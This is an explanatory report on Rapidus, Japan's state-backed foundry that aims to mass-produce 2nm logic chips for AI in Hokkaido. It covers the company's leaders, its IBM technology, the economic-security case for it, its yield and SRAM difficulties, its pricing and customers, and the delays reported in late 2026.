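# Rapidus and its leaders: Japan's state-backed attempt to make 2nm chips for AI

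## Who leads Rapidus and why they say Japan needs it

Rapidus is a Japanese semiconductor company that plans to manufacture some of the world's most advanced chips in Chitose, a city on the northern island of Hokkaido. Its president is Atsuyoshi Koike, an engineer, and its chair is Tetsuro Higashi, who used to run the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron. The technology comes from IBM, and most of the money comes from the Japanese state. The company aims to begin mass production in fiscal 2027, which runs from April 2027 to March 2028. On 13 November 2026 Koike gave a narrower window, from late 2027 to early 2028, according to DIGITIMES's *Rapidus社長明確表態 2奈米晶片最快2027年底量產* (2026).

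Rapidus is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. Many of the best-known chip companies, including Nvidia, own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, most often Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Customers have reason to prefer a manufacturer that sells no chips of its own, because it doesn't compete with them. RIETI's *Japan's ambitious semiconductor plan* attributes TSMC's standing with chip designers to this arrangement and counts it in Rapidus's favour too.

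Rapidus is trying to make logic chips, which process data rather than store it as memory chips do. Phone processors and the accelerators that run AI models are logic chips. "2nm" is the trade name of a generation of chipmaking technology, and "nm" stands for nanometre, a billionth of a metre. The figure no longer measures any single part of the chip, although press reports still describe it as the width of the circuit lines. A new generation fits more transistors in the same area and uses less power for the same work.

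Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3% in 1988 to 10.0% in 2019, according to 吳 (2026) in *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光*. Jun Akabane (2026), an economist at Chuo University, traces the decline in *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and each designed, made, packaged and tested its own chips. A 1986 agreement with the United States then constrained their prices and left Korean rivals free to undercut them. When personal computers created a mass market for cheap memory, Japanese firms were still making high-quality parts for mainframes.

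The change that matters most for Rapidus came in logic chips, where new factories were becoming too expensive for one company to support with its own products alone. TSMC, which opened in 1987, spread the cost over customers from around the world, while Japanese firms kept design and manufacturing together because they saw the combination as their strength. Renesas, the main Japanese maker of logic chips, still manufactures at 40nm, roughly the standard of 2010, and apparently buys anything finer from foreign foundries. Panasonic was making 32nm chips in 2010, but an Israeli company bought the plant that made them four years later. Japan's suppliers have done far better, with over 30% of the world market in chipmaking equipment and about half of the market in materials.

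### The founding

IBM approached Higashi in the summer of 2020. It was developing a 2nm design but had no factory to make it in volume. Higashi went to Koike, and the two men took the idea to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Koike gave this account in an interview with Harukata Takenaka, *Japan's New Model of Advanced Chip Manufacture* (2023). Rapidus was founded on 10 August 2022, according to Koike's slides for a chip conference, *Up and Running with Rapidus* (2025).

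The public launch followed on 11 November. Eight companies invested a total of ¥7.3 billion: Toyota, NTT, Sony, NEC, SoftBank, the car-parts maker Denso, the memory maker Kioxia and MUFG Bank. Rapidus later confirmed the sum in a release carried by Design & Reuse. Asia News Network's *New Japanese firm aims to start producing next-generation semiconductors by 2027* (2022) reports both the investment and an observer's estimate that the venture would cost about ¥5 trillion. The companies had covered roughly 1/700 of that estimate. The government's opening subsidy was ¥70 billion, nearly ten times what the companies had invested.

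Given numbers like these, many people in Japan assumed the ministry had created Rapidus. Kazumi Nishikawa, a METI official, flatly denied this in *Japan Bets on Rapidus in Chips Race* (2023). He said Higashi and Koike decided to form the company and personally approached the eight investors, while METI gave advice and money and told companies how important it considered the field. But *異例の任期5年を終えた経産省局長が振り返るラピダス｢諦めるな､腹をくくって量産をやれ｣と激励されたオランダでの一幕* (山田, 石阪 and 黒崎, 2026) credits Satoshi Nohara, who ran the responsible METI bureau for five years, with leading both the support for TSMC's factory in Kumamoto and the establishment of Rapidus. The initiative probably did come from IBM, Higashi and Koike, but Nishikawa acknowledged that Higashi had chaired the panel that drafted METI's semiconductor strategy, the policy that would fund Rapidus.

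### Koike and the lesson of Trecenti

Koike was born in 1952. He studied materials science at Waseda University, took a doctorate in electronic engineering at Tohoku University and rose through manufacturing management at Hitachi. According to his slides, he then worked at Trecenti Technologies from 2000, at the Japanese arm of the memory company SanDisk from 2006, and at Western Digital's Japanese business from 2016 until he moved to Rapidus.

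Koike often talks about Trecenti, a logic-chip foundry owned 60% by Hitachi and 40% by United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry that was then close to TSMC in size. Trecenti used 300-millimetre wafers when the standard was 200, and it halved the usual production time by processing wafers one at a time, according to Koike. A large American company offered to make Trecenti its sole supplier, but only if Hitachi gave up the foundry, because Hitachi's own chip business competed with the American company's. Hitachi refused, and Koike resigned. In *Japan's New Model of Advanced Chip Manufacture*, he said he had felt some responsibility ever since, as if Trecenti's failure were one reason Japan fell behind in logic chips.

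Koike concludes that a foundry must be neutral between its customers, and Rapidus had eight shareholders and no parent at its founding. His example is a limited precedent for Rapidus. The account is his own, and it concerns a plant that had an experienced foundry as a partner, in a country that was still near the front of the field. Rapidus has no such partner and starts from a national standard of 40nm. Neutrality is also a weaker selling point than he suggested in 2023, because TSMC, the company Rapidus's customers would otherwise use, also makes chips only for others. Koike had named Intel and Samsung as the most likely rivals at 2nm and noted that, of the three, only Rapidus makes chips solely for others.

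### Higashi and the division of work

Higashi was born in Tokyo in 1949 and trained in social science, in which he holds two degrees, rather than engineering. At Tokyo Electron he handled sales to Motorola, then ran equipment divisions before joining the board in 1990. According to *Terry Higashi, Rapidus*, a biography from the industry's trade association, SEMI, he became president and chief executive in 1996, at 46, chairman in 2003 and chief executive again in 2013. He left the company in 2019. Under him, Tokyo Electron was among the most active members of the research consortium that IBM built in Albany, New York, from the early 2000s, which helps explain why IBM called him.

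Higashi also chairs the Leading-edge Semiconductor Technology Center (LSTC), a research association of universities, national institutes and companies. According to its website, it was established on 21 December 2022. LSTC works on chip technology beyond 2nm, develops an AI accelerator designed for 2nm, and trains engineers. In slides from early 2026, it repeats METI's description of LSTC and Rapidus as the two wheels of a cart, with LSTC responsible for open research and Rapidus for mass production.

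METI's *Basic Semiconductor Revitalization Strategy in Japan*, from late 2022, lists Higashi as executive chairman of Rapidus and Koike as president and representative director, the officer who can legally bind a Japanese company. So Koike runs the business, and he is usually the one who talks about processes, customers and dates. Higashi chairs the board and connects the company to the research association, equipment makers and government. Their roles overlap somewhat, since Koike also sits with a second Rapidus representative on the LSTC committee that sets research themes, according to a chart from METI Kyushu.

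### The argument from economic security

Both men present Rapidus as a matter of national security as well as business. They argue that Japan needs its own source of advanced chips because a modern economy cannot do without them and nearly all of them come from a few places, above all Taiwan.

In May 2023, Koike warned in the Nikkei newspaper that Japan will collapse without solid technology in advanced semiconductors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Technology is the Guarantee of Economic Security*. A month earlier, Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the METI minister, had told The Japan Times that Japan must make such chips at home if it is to excel in AI and self-driving cars. Higashi told The Japan Times in May 2023 that, with help from the government and Japan's equipment makers, Rapidus could quickly get up to speed in competing with TSMC and Samsung.

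Koike and Nishimura's case depends on a forecast that AI will make the newest chips as necessary to ordinary industry as older ones are now. The worldwide chip shortage that began in 2020 is the usual evidence that chips are indispensable, but it is weak evidence for Rapidus because the Japanese industries that suffered, including carmakers, mostly buy chips several generations older than 2nm.

The second step is better supported. Akira Amari, who chaired the ruling party's parliamentary group on chips, told an industry exhibition in December 2022 that a blockade of the Taiwan Strait would cut off 70 to 80% of the supply of cutting-edge logic chips. METI's figures, which Akabane reproduces, give Taiwan a lower share, 60% of manufacturing at 10nm and below in 2023, with the rest in South Korea and the United States. Amari may have had a narrower class of chips in mind. With either figure,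 a blockade would be a severe shock to every country that buys these chips.

The emphasis had shifted by 11 June 2026, when Higashi and Koike visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and the remarks reported in the press were more about friendly countries than about dangers. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2026) records the visit but not what they discussed. Koike spoke of working "hand-in-hand with Europe", according to *Japan's Rapidus to cooperate with British, Italian institutions* (2026), a Jiji news agency report carried by Tuoi Tre News. Rapidus was about to sign research agreements with public bodies in Britain and Italy, and the government hoped to open sales channels in both countries. Takaichi said she wanted such efforts to go ahead "mainly among like-minded nations".

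### Does one factory reduce dependence?

Critics object most to the third step of the argument, from the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan to a factory in Hokkaido. Even if Rapidus succeeds, it will still be using a process licensed from IBM. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. They reportedly cost ¥20 billion to ¥30 billion each, and Rapidus has to compete with TSMC and Samsung to get them.

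METI replies that it never promised self-sufficiency. In its 2022 strategy, it called it "essential that allies and like-minded countries and regions work together", and built on principles that Japan and the United States had agreed that May. Nishikawa also disputed that the technology was simply American, since Japanese companies had worked on it in Albany for some twenty years. The argument has some merit, because a blockade of the Taiwan Strait would not stop a machine already installed in Chitose or cancel a licence. Rapidus would still be exposed to the export rules of two friendly governments and to the supply of spare parts and servicing for ASML's machines, but for a Japanese government that looks better than exposure to a possible war zone.

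Scale is the bigger problem. Koike said in 2023 that Rapidus would take medium-sized orders rather than give a whole factory to one customer, as TSMC does for Apple. A plant like that might keep selected Japanese users supplied in a crisis, but it could not replace Taiwan's chip production.

It is also unclear who those Japanese users are, since Akabane finds virtually no industry in Japan that uses 2nm chips today. Rapidus opened a marketing subsidiary in California in 2024, and in June 2026 most of the 60-odd companies it was courting were in the United States. Akabane concludes that Rapidus adds Japan to a supply chain that runs from Dutch machines to American data centres, and gives companies like Apple and Nvidia another supplier, but does little to strengthen the supply chain for Japanese industry.

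Whether that is a failure depends on the definition of economic security. In 2020 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party divided the idea into "strategic autonomy" and "strategic indispensability". Autonomy is the ability to keep essential functions going under outside pressure. Indispensability means supplying something that other countries cannot easily get elsewhere, so that they are reluctant to harm Japan. Akabane judges Rapidus by autonomy and concludes that it falls short. Nishikawa, in *Japan's Economic Security and Strategic Technology Policy* (2025), stressed indispensability, though his example from the chip industry was silicon wafers, where Japanese firms already have that position. A 2nm plant with American customers could also gain that position, but only if those customers would have trouble replacing it, and they can also turn to TSMC, Samsung or Intel. Mathieu Duchâtel argues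 in a discussion for Brookings that success would widen the technological gap between Japan and China, a security benefit that does not depend on Japanese buyers.

Akabane does see a possible case for Rapidus. Japanese carmakers may need 2nm chips for autonomous driving within a decade, and Rapidus would strengthen the domestic supply chain if it specialised in them. He calls this a hypothesis still to be tested.

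### Why not leave it to TSMC?

TSMC already makes chips in Japan through a joint venture with Sony, Denso and Toyota. Their plant in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, has been producing 12nm to 28nm logic chips for cars, industrial machinery and consumer electronics since late 2024. These chips are old by world standards but well ahead of anything Japanese companies make themselves. Akabane judges Kumamoto on the same criteria that make him doubt Rapidus, but he views it favourably because its buyers are in Japan, many of them nearby, and Japanese suppliers provide equipment and materials. TSMC plans a second Kumamoto plant that would make 3nm and 4nm chips in 2027, within a generation of Rapidus's target. Subsidies for the two plants total about ¥1.2 trillion, less than the ¥1.7 trillion METI had approved for Rapidus by 2025.

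| | TSMC in Kumamoto | Rapidus in Chitose |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 12–28nm; 3nm and 4nm planned for a second plant | 2nm |
| Production | Since late 2024 | Planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Source of the process | TSMC | IBM |
| Likely buyers | Japanese makers of cars, machinery and electronics | Mostly American companies |

The objection to relying on the Kumamoto factory is that TSMC owns over 80% of the venture. Critics whom Akabane cites add that the masks that carry the circuit patterns are still designed in Taiwan, and the finished chips are still packaged there. If so, a blockade of Taiwan could stop production at Kumamoto even if the factory were undamaged. Rapidus plans to do everything in Japan, including packaging, so its claim to be the better insurance is sound on this point, provided it can make the chips.

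METI has treated the two projects as complements. Its 2022 strategy calls first for more capacity to make chips for everyday connected devices, then for next-generation chips developed with the United States. That explains why Japan might want both kinds of factory, but the reasoning is less convincing when the TSMC plant in Japan makes 3nm chips.

In *Integrating Semiconductor Research and Production* (2023), Koike explained why Rapidus chose Hokkaido over Kyushu, where suppliers and engineers already cluster around TSMC. He said Kyushu offered no advantage because competition for staff would have been too intense, while graduates were leaving Hokkaido because they couldn't find work. Nishikawa said Rapidus needed about 100 hectares of ready land, which few places in Japan had.

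## How IBM's 2nm technology is being turned into a working factory

IBM supplies the transistor design that Rapidus's factory depends on, and the research behind it. In May 2021 IBM announced the world's first chip with 2nm technology, developed at its laboratory in Albany, New York (IBM, 2021). The test chip, built on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, had about 50 billion transistors. IBM projected that the technology would give 45% more performance than the 7nm chips then on sale, or use 75% less energy. An IBM vice president expected foundries to begin production in late 2024, according to *IBM Research Debuts 2nm Test Chip with 50 Billion Transistors* (2021) from NY CREATES, which runs the Albany complex. Rapidus aims to start about three years later.

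IBM could not offer Rapidus experience in mass-producing the chip. It transferred its factories to another manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, in 2015 and now has a respected research team but no chip plants, according to heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*.

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a control electrode, the gate, determines whether current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel. In the previous type of transistor, the gate touches the channel on three sides, and more current leaks through the switched-off transistor as the channel gets smaller. In IBM's version, the gate wraps all the way around each of three thin, stacked sheets of silicon. This gate-all-around (GAA) design reduces the leakage, as Tom's Hardware's *IBM Unveils World's First 2nm Chip with Nanosheet Tech* explains.

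The design is hard to build. A factory lays down alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium, and fills the gaps, only a few nanometres high, with insulator and metal. *Etch and patterning development for 2nm node nanosheet devices*, a paper from IBM Research, describes one difficulty. The features are so deep and narrow that etching particles can't easily enter and waste gases can't easily escape.

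IBM and Rapidus announced their partnership on 13 December 2022 (IBM, 2022). They agreed to develop IBM's 2nm technology further for use in Rapidus's factory. Rapidus would send engineers to work with IBM's researchers in Albany, in a complex that also hosts Samsung. Mass production was to start in the second half of the 2020s. Around the time of the announcement, IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan* described the 2nm devices as "still in their early stage".

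So Rapidus was getting a share in unfinished research. Even a finished process would need a lot of work in Chitose, because a 2nm wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and engineers have to find the right temperatures, gas flows and timings for their own machines. IBM has moved on to later generations, and in June 2026 it unveiled a 0.7nm research chip with nearly twice the density of its 2021 chip (IBM, 2026).

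### From a working transistor to a product

Chipmakers usually check a new process in a few steps. One of the earliest is testing SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor from the same transistors as its logic. The steps overlap, since engineers work on yield from the first wafers, but trouble at one tends to delay the rest.

| Step | What success shows | Rapidus in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
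| Transistor | A single switch turns on and off as designed | Announced in July 2025 |
| SRAM | Large numbers of tiny, closely matched transistors work together | Due by summer 2026; reportedly still failing in November |
| Customer's test chip | Another company's circuit works when this factory makes it | Planned for late 2026 |
| Acceptable yield | Enough chips work on each wafer to cover its cost | No published figure |
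| Volume | The factory repeats the result on thousands of wafers a month | Planned for the second half of fiscal 2027 |

Rapidus built its factory quickly. It broke ground on IIM-1, its first plant, in September 2023, finished the clean room in 2024 and received its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) printing machine that December. The machine exposed its first wafer on 1 April 2025, the pilot line started that month, and by June Rapidus had connected more than 200 pieces of equipment, according to a company release carried by Design & Reuse. Koike doubted that anyone else had got EUV working within three months and said "none of us slept" to get to that stage, according to Taipei Times (2025).

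On 18 July 2025 Rapidus announced that it had made working GAA transistors. Koike did not disclose how many chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* lists what engineers measure at this stage, including the voltage at which a transistor turns on, the current it passes when on, the current it leaks when off, and how sharply it switches between on and off. Rapidus did not publish its results.

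The prototype showed that Rapidus could build IBM's transistor on its own machines less than two years after breaking ground. That is impressive for a company's first factory, but it covers only the first row of the table. A commenter on SemiWiki, an industry forum, praised the speed and asked for SRAM test data.

Rapidus says in a release on Design & Reuse that it met its wafer-processing goals for the year to March 2026. It says it verified the transistors on 300-millimetre wafers, gave early customers a preliminary process design kit (the rules and models they need to design chips for the factory) and prepared to make prototypes. TrendForce, citing the trade publication Nikkei XTech, reports that Rapidus planned to start on customer-designed test chips by late 2026.

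Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, determines what each usable chip costs. A simple model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random. If a wafer has on average D fatal defects per square centimetre and each chip has an area of A square centimetres, the share of chips with no fatal defect is

Y = e^(−A × D)

When D is 0.2, about 82% of one-square-centimetre chips work, but only 20% of eight-square-centimetre chips do. Eight square centimetres is close to the largest area a printing machine can expose at once. Spare circuits let designers recover some damaged chips, but a large AI processor still needs a much cleaner process than a small chip. A yield figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also gives the size of the chip.

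Rapidus plans to start production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028. Output would rise from 6,000 wafers a month to 25,000 in about a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. Wang's *Rapidus aims for 2nm ramp in FY2027 with fourfold capacity boost* reports that full-scale production was always due in fiscal 2028.

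Kazuyoshi Saito, an analyst at IwaiCosmo Securities, said it is "extremely difficult" to run a factory around the clock with steady yields and still make money, and that even Samsung has struggled (Okasaka and Nussey, *Analysis-Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*, Reuters, 2026).

### Processing one wafer at a time

Koike plans to compete on speed. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Rapidus promised at the Hot Chips conference in August 2025 to finish 2nm wafers in 50 days, instead of the typical 120, and urgent orders in 15. It plans to do this with single-wafer processing, which Koike used at Trecenti.

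In most modern factories, many machines already process wafers one at a time, including those that print and etch the patterns. The main exceptions are furnaces and cleaning baths, which take dozens of wafers at once and sometimes more than a hundred. Suppose a furnace holds 100 wafers and takes five hours. It averages 20 wafers an hour, but none can leave until the five hours are up, and the first to arrive may have waited a long time for the furnace to fill. A single-wafer machine that takes six minutes per wafer processes only 10 an hour, but each wafer can move on after six minutes. To match the furnace's output, the factory has to buy, house and maintain two such machines.

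Koike also expects single-wafer processing to help engineers learn faster. A furnace treats all 100 wafers the same way, so a mistake can ruin the whole batch before anyone measures the result. When wafers are processed one at a time, engineers can measure each one, adjust the settings for the next, or try several settings on the same day. Faster production also allows more experiments. A team that needs finished wafers before its next experiment gets three rounds a year if a wafer takes 120 days, and seven if it takes 50. Learning faster could matter more to Rapidus than delivering quickly, because it is trying to catch up with TSMC.

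The drawback is cost. Rapidus presents the service as an express lane for customers who will pay more, and TechSpot's *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans* calls it an open question whether the model is economical at the volumes that advanced logic chips need. Rapidus will also find 50 days easiest to achieve when it has few customers, because queues for machines lengthen as orders fill the plant. But it can only recover the cost of its equipment by keeping the machines busy.

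### Packaging and high-bandwidth memory

Large AI processors increasingly consist of several smaller chips, called chiplets, joined in one package, partly to improve yield. In the example above, only 20% of chips measuring eight square centimetres work. Dividing the design into eight chiplets lets the manufacturer test each one, discard the 18% that fail, and assemble the package entirely from good ones. However, this requires extra wiring between the chiplets, and assembly can go wrong in new ways.

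Packaging also connects an AI processor to its memory. AI models move enormous amounts of data, and a processor fetching it from across a circuit board sits idle much of the time. Designers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips, next to the processor. Thousands of fine wires connect the two, usually through a thin layer beneath them called an interposer. Rapidus does not make HBM, so it or its customers will have to buy the memory elsewhere, but Rapidus must be able to attach it to deliver finished AI accelerators.

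In June 2024, IBM and Rapidus announced a second agreement, under which IBM also provides packaging technology and engineers from both companies develop it at IBM's sites in North America (IBM, 2024). The work is part of a project run by NEDO, the public research agency that passes METI's research money to Rapidus.

Rapidus began installing packaging equipment in April 2025 at a Seiko Epson plant in Chitose. A year later, Koike said the prototype line there was in full operation, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). Engineers can practise packaging with dummy chips, so this line can be ready well before IIM-1 produces any 2nm processors.

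### The reports of missing SRAM and low yield

On 10 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had still not made working SRAM. According to its unnamed sources, the company had needed stable SRAM production by the summer to start on time, and was now at least several months behind. Clean-room dust and particles were also a continuing problem. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026) summarises the report, and 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) adds that the sources thought Rapidus might still succeed after a delay of several years.

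The Jiji news agency then reported that Rapidus was struggling to raise its yield and that mass production would probably slip to fiscal 2028. *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026), an article in the Japanese business monthly FACTA, describes both reports and concludes that the company's real position is even worse.

These reports can be true even if the transistors of July 2025 worked properly. An ordinary SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form a loop that holds a 1 or a 0, and the other two connect the loop to the rest of the chip. The connecting transistors have to overpower the loop when writing a new bit but leave it undisturbed when reading, so a change that makes writing more reliable can make reading less reliable. If the relative strengths of the six transistors are wrong, the cell can lose its data even though each transistor switches properly on its own.

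The number of cells makes this much harder. TSMC fits about 38 million bits of SRAM into a square millimetre at 2nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node*. An advanced processor can contain hundreds of millions of cells. If one cell in a million fails, a memory of 300 million cells has 300 faults. Spare cells can replace only a limited number of bad ones, so they can't make up for a process that routinely produces them.

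TSMC's GAA transistors are more closely matched than its older ones, which lets SRAM run at a voltage 20 to 35 millivolts lower, according to Fudzilla.

The particles are probably a separate problem. Stray dust destroys only some cells, so it would lower the yield but would not normally stop all SRAM from working. A complete failure would point to a fault in the process, such as poorly matched transistors or bad connections between them.

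How serious the SRAM problem is depends on what Bloomberg's sources meant by "working". They may have meant that no cell holds a bit reliably, or that small groups of cells work but large memories don't. The first would be alarming, because initial test runs typically include simple SRAM cells, according to heise online. Rapidus had also announced its transistors sixteen months before the report, so at the promised 50 days per wafer it would have had time for nine full rounds of experiments.

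According to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), Nikkei reported on 3 December that Rapidus is well behind schedule in improving the performance of on-chip memory and also has trouble with the techniques it needs for stable mass production.

In October, Higashi had said the project was on schedule for mass production but gave no details, and Koike had told Okasaka and Nussey that preparations were on schedule and conditions were better than he had expected in 2022. After Bloomberg's report, a spokesperson repeated the target of mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and said research and development details were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). The company also pointed out that in September, a panel of outside experts commissioned by a government body had found that its research was making progress.

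Ryosei Akazawa, the METI minister, also cited the outside experts when he rejected the reports on 13 November and insisted that the project was going to plan. FACTA accuses him of accepting their assessment uncritically. Also on 13 November, Koike gave his window of late 2027 to early 2028, which is the same period as the second half of fiscal 2027.

None of these replies settles the matter. A project can make progress and still miss a deadline, so the panel's finding is consistent with both accounts. Rapidus has good reason to keep a process in development confidential, but it could have said that its SRAM works without revealing how the memory is made. TSMC published the density of its 2nm SRAM in 2024, before it began volume production. Bloomberg's account relies on anonymous sources, but Nikkei also found delays in the on-chip memory. The SRAM work is very probably late, though it's much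 less certain that Rapidus has no working cells.

Jiji's prediction was at least partly right. Nikkei reported that Rapidus has moved its high-performance AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later but still plans to start making simpler 2nm chips in the second half of fiscal 2027.

Whether Rapidus meets even that date will depend on what it counts as mass production. Yoshimitsu Kobayashi, an independent director, says the company is aiming for a yield of at least 80%. Koike and Atsuo Shimizu, another representative director, did not fully agree that all of management shares this definition, according to 金融界. Nikkei expects yields to improve slowly after production begins. Without an agreed minimum, Rapidus could announce the start of mass production by March 2028 even if most of the chips on its wafers still fail.

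## Which AI chips Rapidus plans to make, and for whom

Under the business plan that METI approved in 2025, Rapidus would start with chips for AI data centres. It would seek its earliest orders from companies that design custom AI chips, like the accelerators Google and Amazon develop for their own data centres. Chips for cars, robots and other devices would come later, according to METI's summary of the plan, *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*. The schedule that Rapidus announced in December 2026 instead puts chips for cars, robots and other devices before those for AI data centres.

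### What Koike says about demand

In April 2025, as the pilot line started up, Koike said Rapidus was in talks with Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*. On 26 February 2026 he told a press conference that more than 60 companies were in active discussions about chips for AI, robotics and edge computing, which runs software on a device rather than in a distant data centre. "Since the start of the year, customers' demands for cutting-edge chips have surged," he said, according to 3DTested's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*. By late August he was calling demand from AI and data centres a "powerful tailwind", according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Rapidus’s 2nm Speed Strategy* (2026), which cites an article in the Japanese publication ITmedia.

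Demand for AI chips is strong, but it's less clear how much of it will reach Rapidus. The business plan forecasts that the world's 2nm factories will fall about 10 to 30% short of demand in 2030. Rapidus made that estimate itself in 2025, partly from SEMI's data on factories, though METI adds that several other analyses found a similar gap. A shortage would make chip designers more willing to try a new foundry. But it would also help Samsung and Intel, and a company short of chips needs a factory that already works. The published number of companies in talks stayed at just over 60 from February to June 2026, despite the surge Koike described.

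### Speed, design help and price

Koike offers customers fast prototypes and help designing them. When a company finds a mistake in a test chip, it has to correct the design and wait for new wafers. Rapidus promises to deliver them in 50 days instead of the usual 120, which would shorten each round of corrections by 70 days. That matters most to a start-up, which has to pay its engineers while it waits and may have only one product.

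Small companies also lack the large design teams that Apple or Google can put on a 2nm chip. Rapidus is developing design software for them, including AI tools, that covers both the chip and its package, and it plans to improve the tools with data from its own factory. It also has an engineering partnership with HCLTech, an Indian technology company, according to EconoTimes. According to METI's summary, processing wafers one at a time lets the factory make many different products efficiently, which should make small orders easier to handle.

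It is less clear what customers will pay. On 8 July 2026, Koike told a seminar in Karuizawa that Rapidus would set its 2nm prices "at the same level as, or a little lower than," TSMC's. According to Jiji Press' *Rapidus to Sell Advanced Chips at No Higher than TSMC Price*, he admitted that Rapidus could not set prices independently. Seven weeks later, in the ITmedia article, he compared its pricing to that of the Shinkansen, Japan's high-speed railway, which costs more than a local train.

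The two statements are compatible if the first describes an ordinary order and the second an urgent one. Rapidus could match TSMC's price for wafers delivered in 50 days and charge extra for its 15-day service, just as Shinkansen passengers pay a supplement on top of the basic fare for a faster train. Koike probably meant this, but Rapidus has no public price list to confirm it.

Jiji puts TSMC's price at around ¥3 million to ¥3.5 million per wafer. 三立新聞網's *劍指台積電！日大廠放話不能輸 超殺代工搶市價曝光了* (2026) reports that range as Rapidus's target price, far below TSMC's. Jiji is more likely to be right, since Koike promised at most a small discount.

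Even if Rapidus matches TSMC's price per wafer, each working chip will cost customers more if fewer of the chips on the wafer work. Suppose a ¥3 million wafer has room for 60 large AI processors. Each working processor costs ¥100,000 if half of them work, and ¥200,000 if only a quarter do. Customers will pay for Rapidus's low yield unless it agrees to charge only for working chips.

### From first talks to a binding order

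A chip designer commits to a foundry in stages. After the first talks, its engineers use a preliminary process design kit (PDK) to estimate how fast and how large their chip would be. If they like the result, the company asks for a rough price, designs the chip with the full kit and pays for a small batch of test chips. It usually places a binding order for large numbers of wafers only after the test chips work.

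Rapidus released its preliminary kit in December 2025. By April 2026 about ten companies had reached the stage of rough price estimates, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). METI does not name them. Its reviewers have seen details of the negotiations, but the ministry does not publish them, to avoid weakening Rapidus's position against competitors.

| Stage | Companies known to be there in early December 2026 |
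|---|---|
| Talks | More than 60, including the five American companies Koike named in 2025 and, reportedly, the AI chip designer Tenstorrent |
| Rough price estimate | About ten, unnamed |
| Chip development | Fujitsu and IBM Japan, with public money |
| Test chip | None named; Rapidus planned to start by late 2026 |
| Binding volume order | None announced |

Fujitsu and IBM Japan are the furthest along of Rapidus's publicly named potential customers. In April 2026 NEDO decided to provide about ¥76 billion for their plan to develop AI chips, and the two will probably hire Rapidus to manufacture them, according to a Jiji report published by Nation Thailand, *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026). Fujitsu is working on a dedicated AI chip for servers, according to TrendForce.

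These projects are weak evidence that Rapidus can win customers on the open market. Fujitsu is a Rapidus shareholder, and IBM Japan's parent company licensed Rapidus the process. NEDO, which is paying for the Fujitsu and IBM Japan chips, also funds Rapidus's research. The projects could still help, because Rapidus needs real designs to practise on and other companies will want to see someone go first.

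Nvidia would be a much bigger customer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Tokyo on 15 July 2026 that he had high expectations of Rapidus's potential, according to TechNews's *黃仁勳訪日：對 Rapidus 未來發展潛力高度期待* (2026). The remark is encouraging, but it isn't enough to place Nvidia at any of the stages in the table.

Rapidus very probably has no volume order. In July, James (2026) wrote in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (Tom's Hardware) that the company lacked "a single committed volume customer". In September, 横山 (2026) still listed finding customers among its main obstacles in *〈政府出資は4000億円へ〉国の強力支援を正当化する｢究極の顧客｣､ラピダスが挑む2ナノ半導体量産化という高い山*. On 3 December, a Rapidus spokesperson called chip designers "potential customers". A secret order is possible, since chip companies often keep quiet about their suppliers, but Rapidus would have good reason to announce one.

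METI's advisers knew about this risk when they recommended the plan in 2025. They wrote in *次世代半導体等小委員会による答申* that Rapidus was not yet assured of customers, but they found its strategy sound after examining its list of likely customers and the expected size and timing of their orders. A large order would have been odd at that point, because Rapidus had not released even the preliminary kit.

### Two design kits

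A design kit gives engineers the minimum width and spacing of the wires on a chip. It also lets them simulate how fast the transistors switch and how much current they leak. The foundry gets these figures by measuring its wafers, so it can't finish the kit while it is still making large changes to the process. If it changes the transistors later, its customers may have to redo part of their designs.

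Rapidus had planned to release two full kits in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. The standard kit is for chips in cars and robots, and the high-performance kit is for chips in AI data centres. Both use the same 2nm process, but the high-performance kit has more complex circuits. On 3 December 2026, Nikkei reported that the standard kit would be released in early 2027 at the soonest and the high-performance kit around 2028. According to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), the company will probably make only limited numbers of standard chips in fiscal 2027, and full-scale output of AI chips will have to wait until fiscal 2028 or later.

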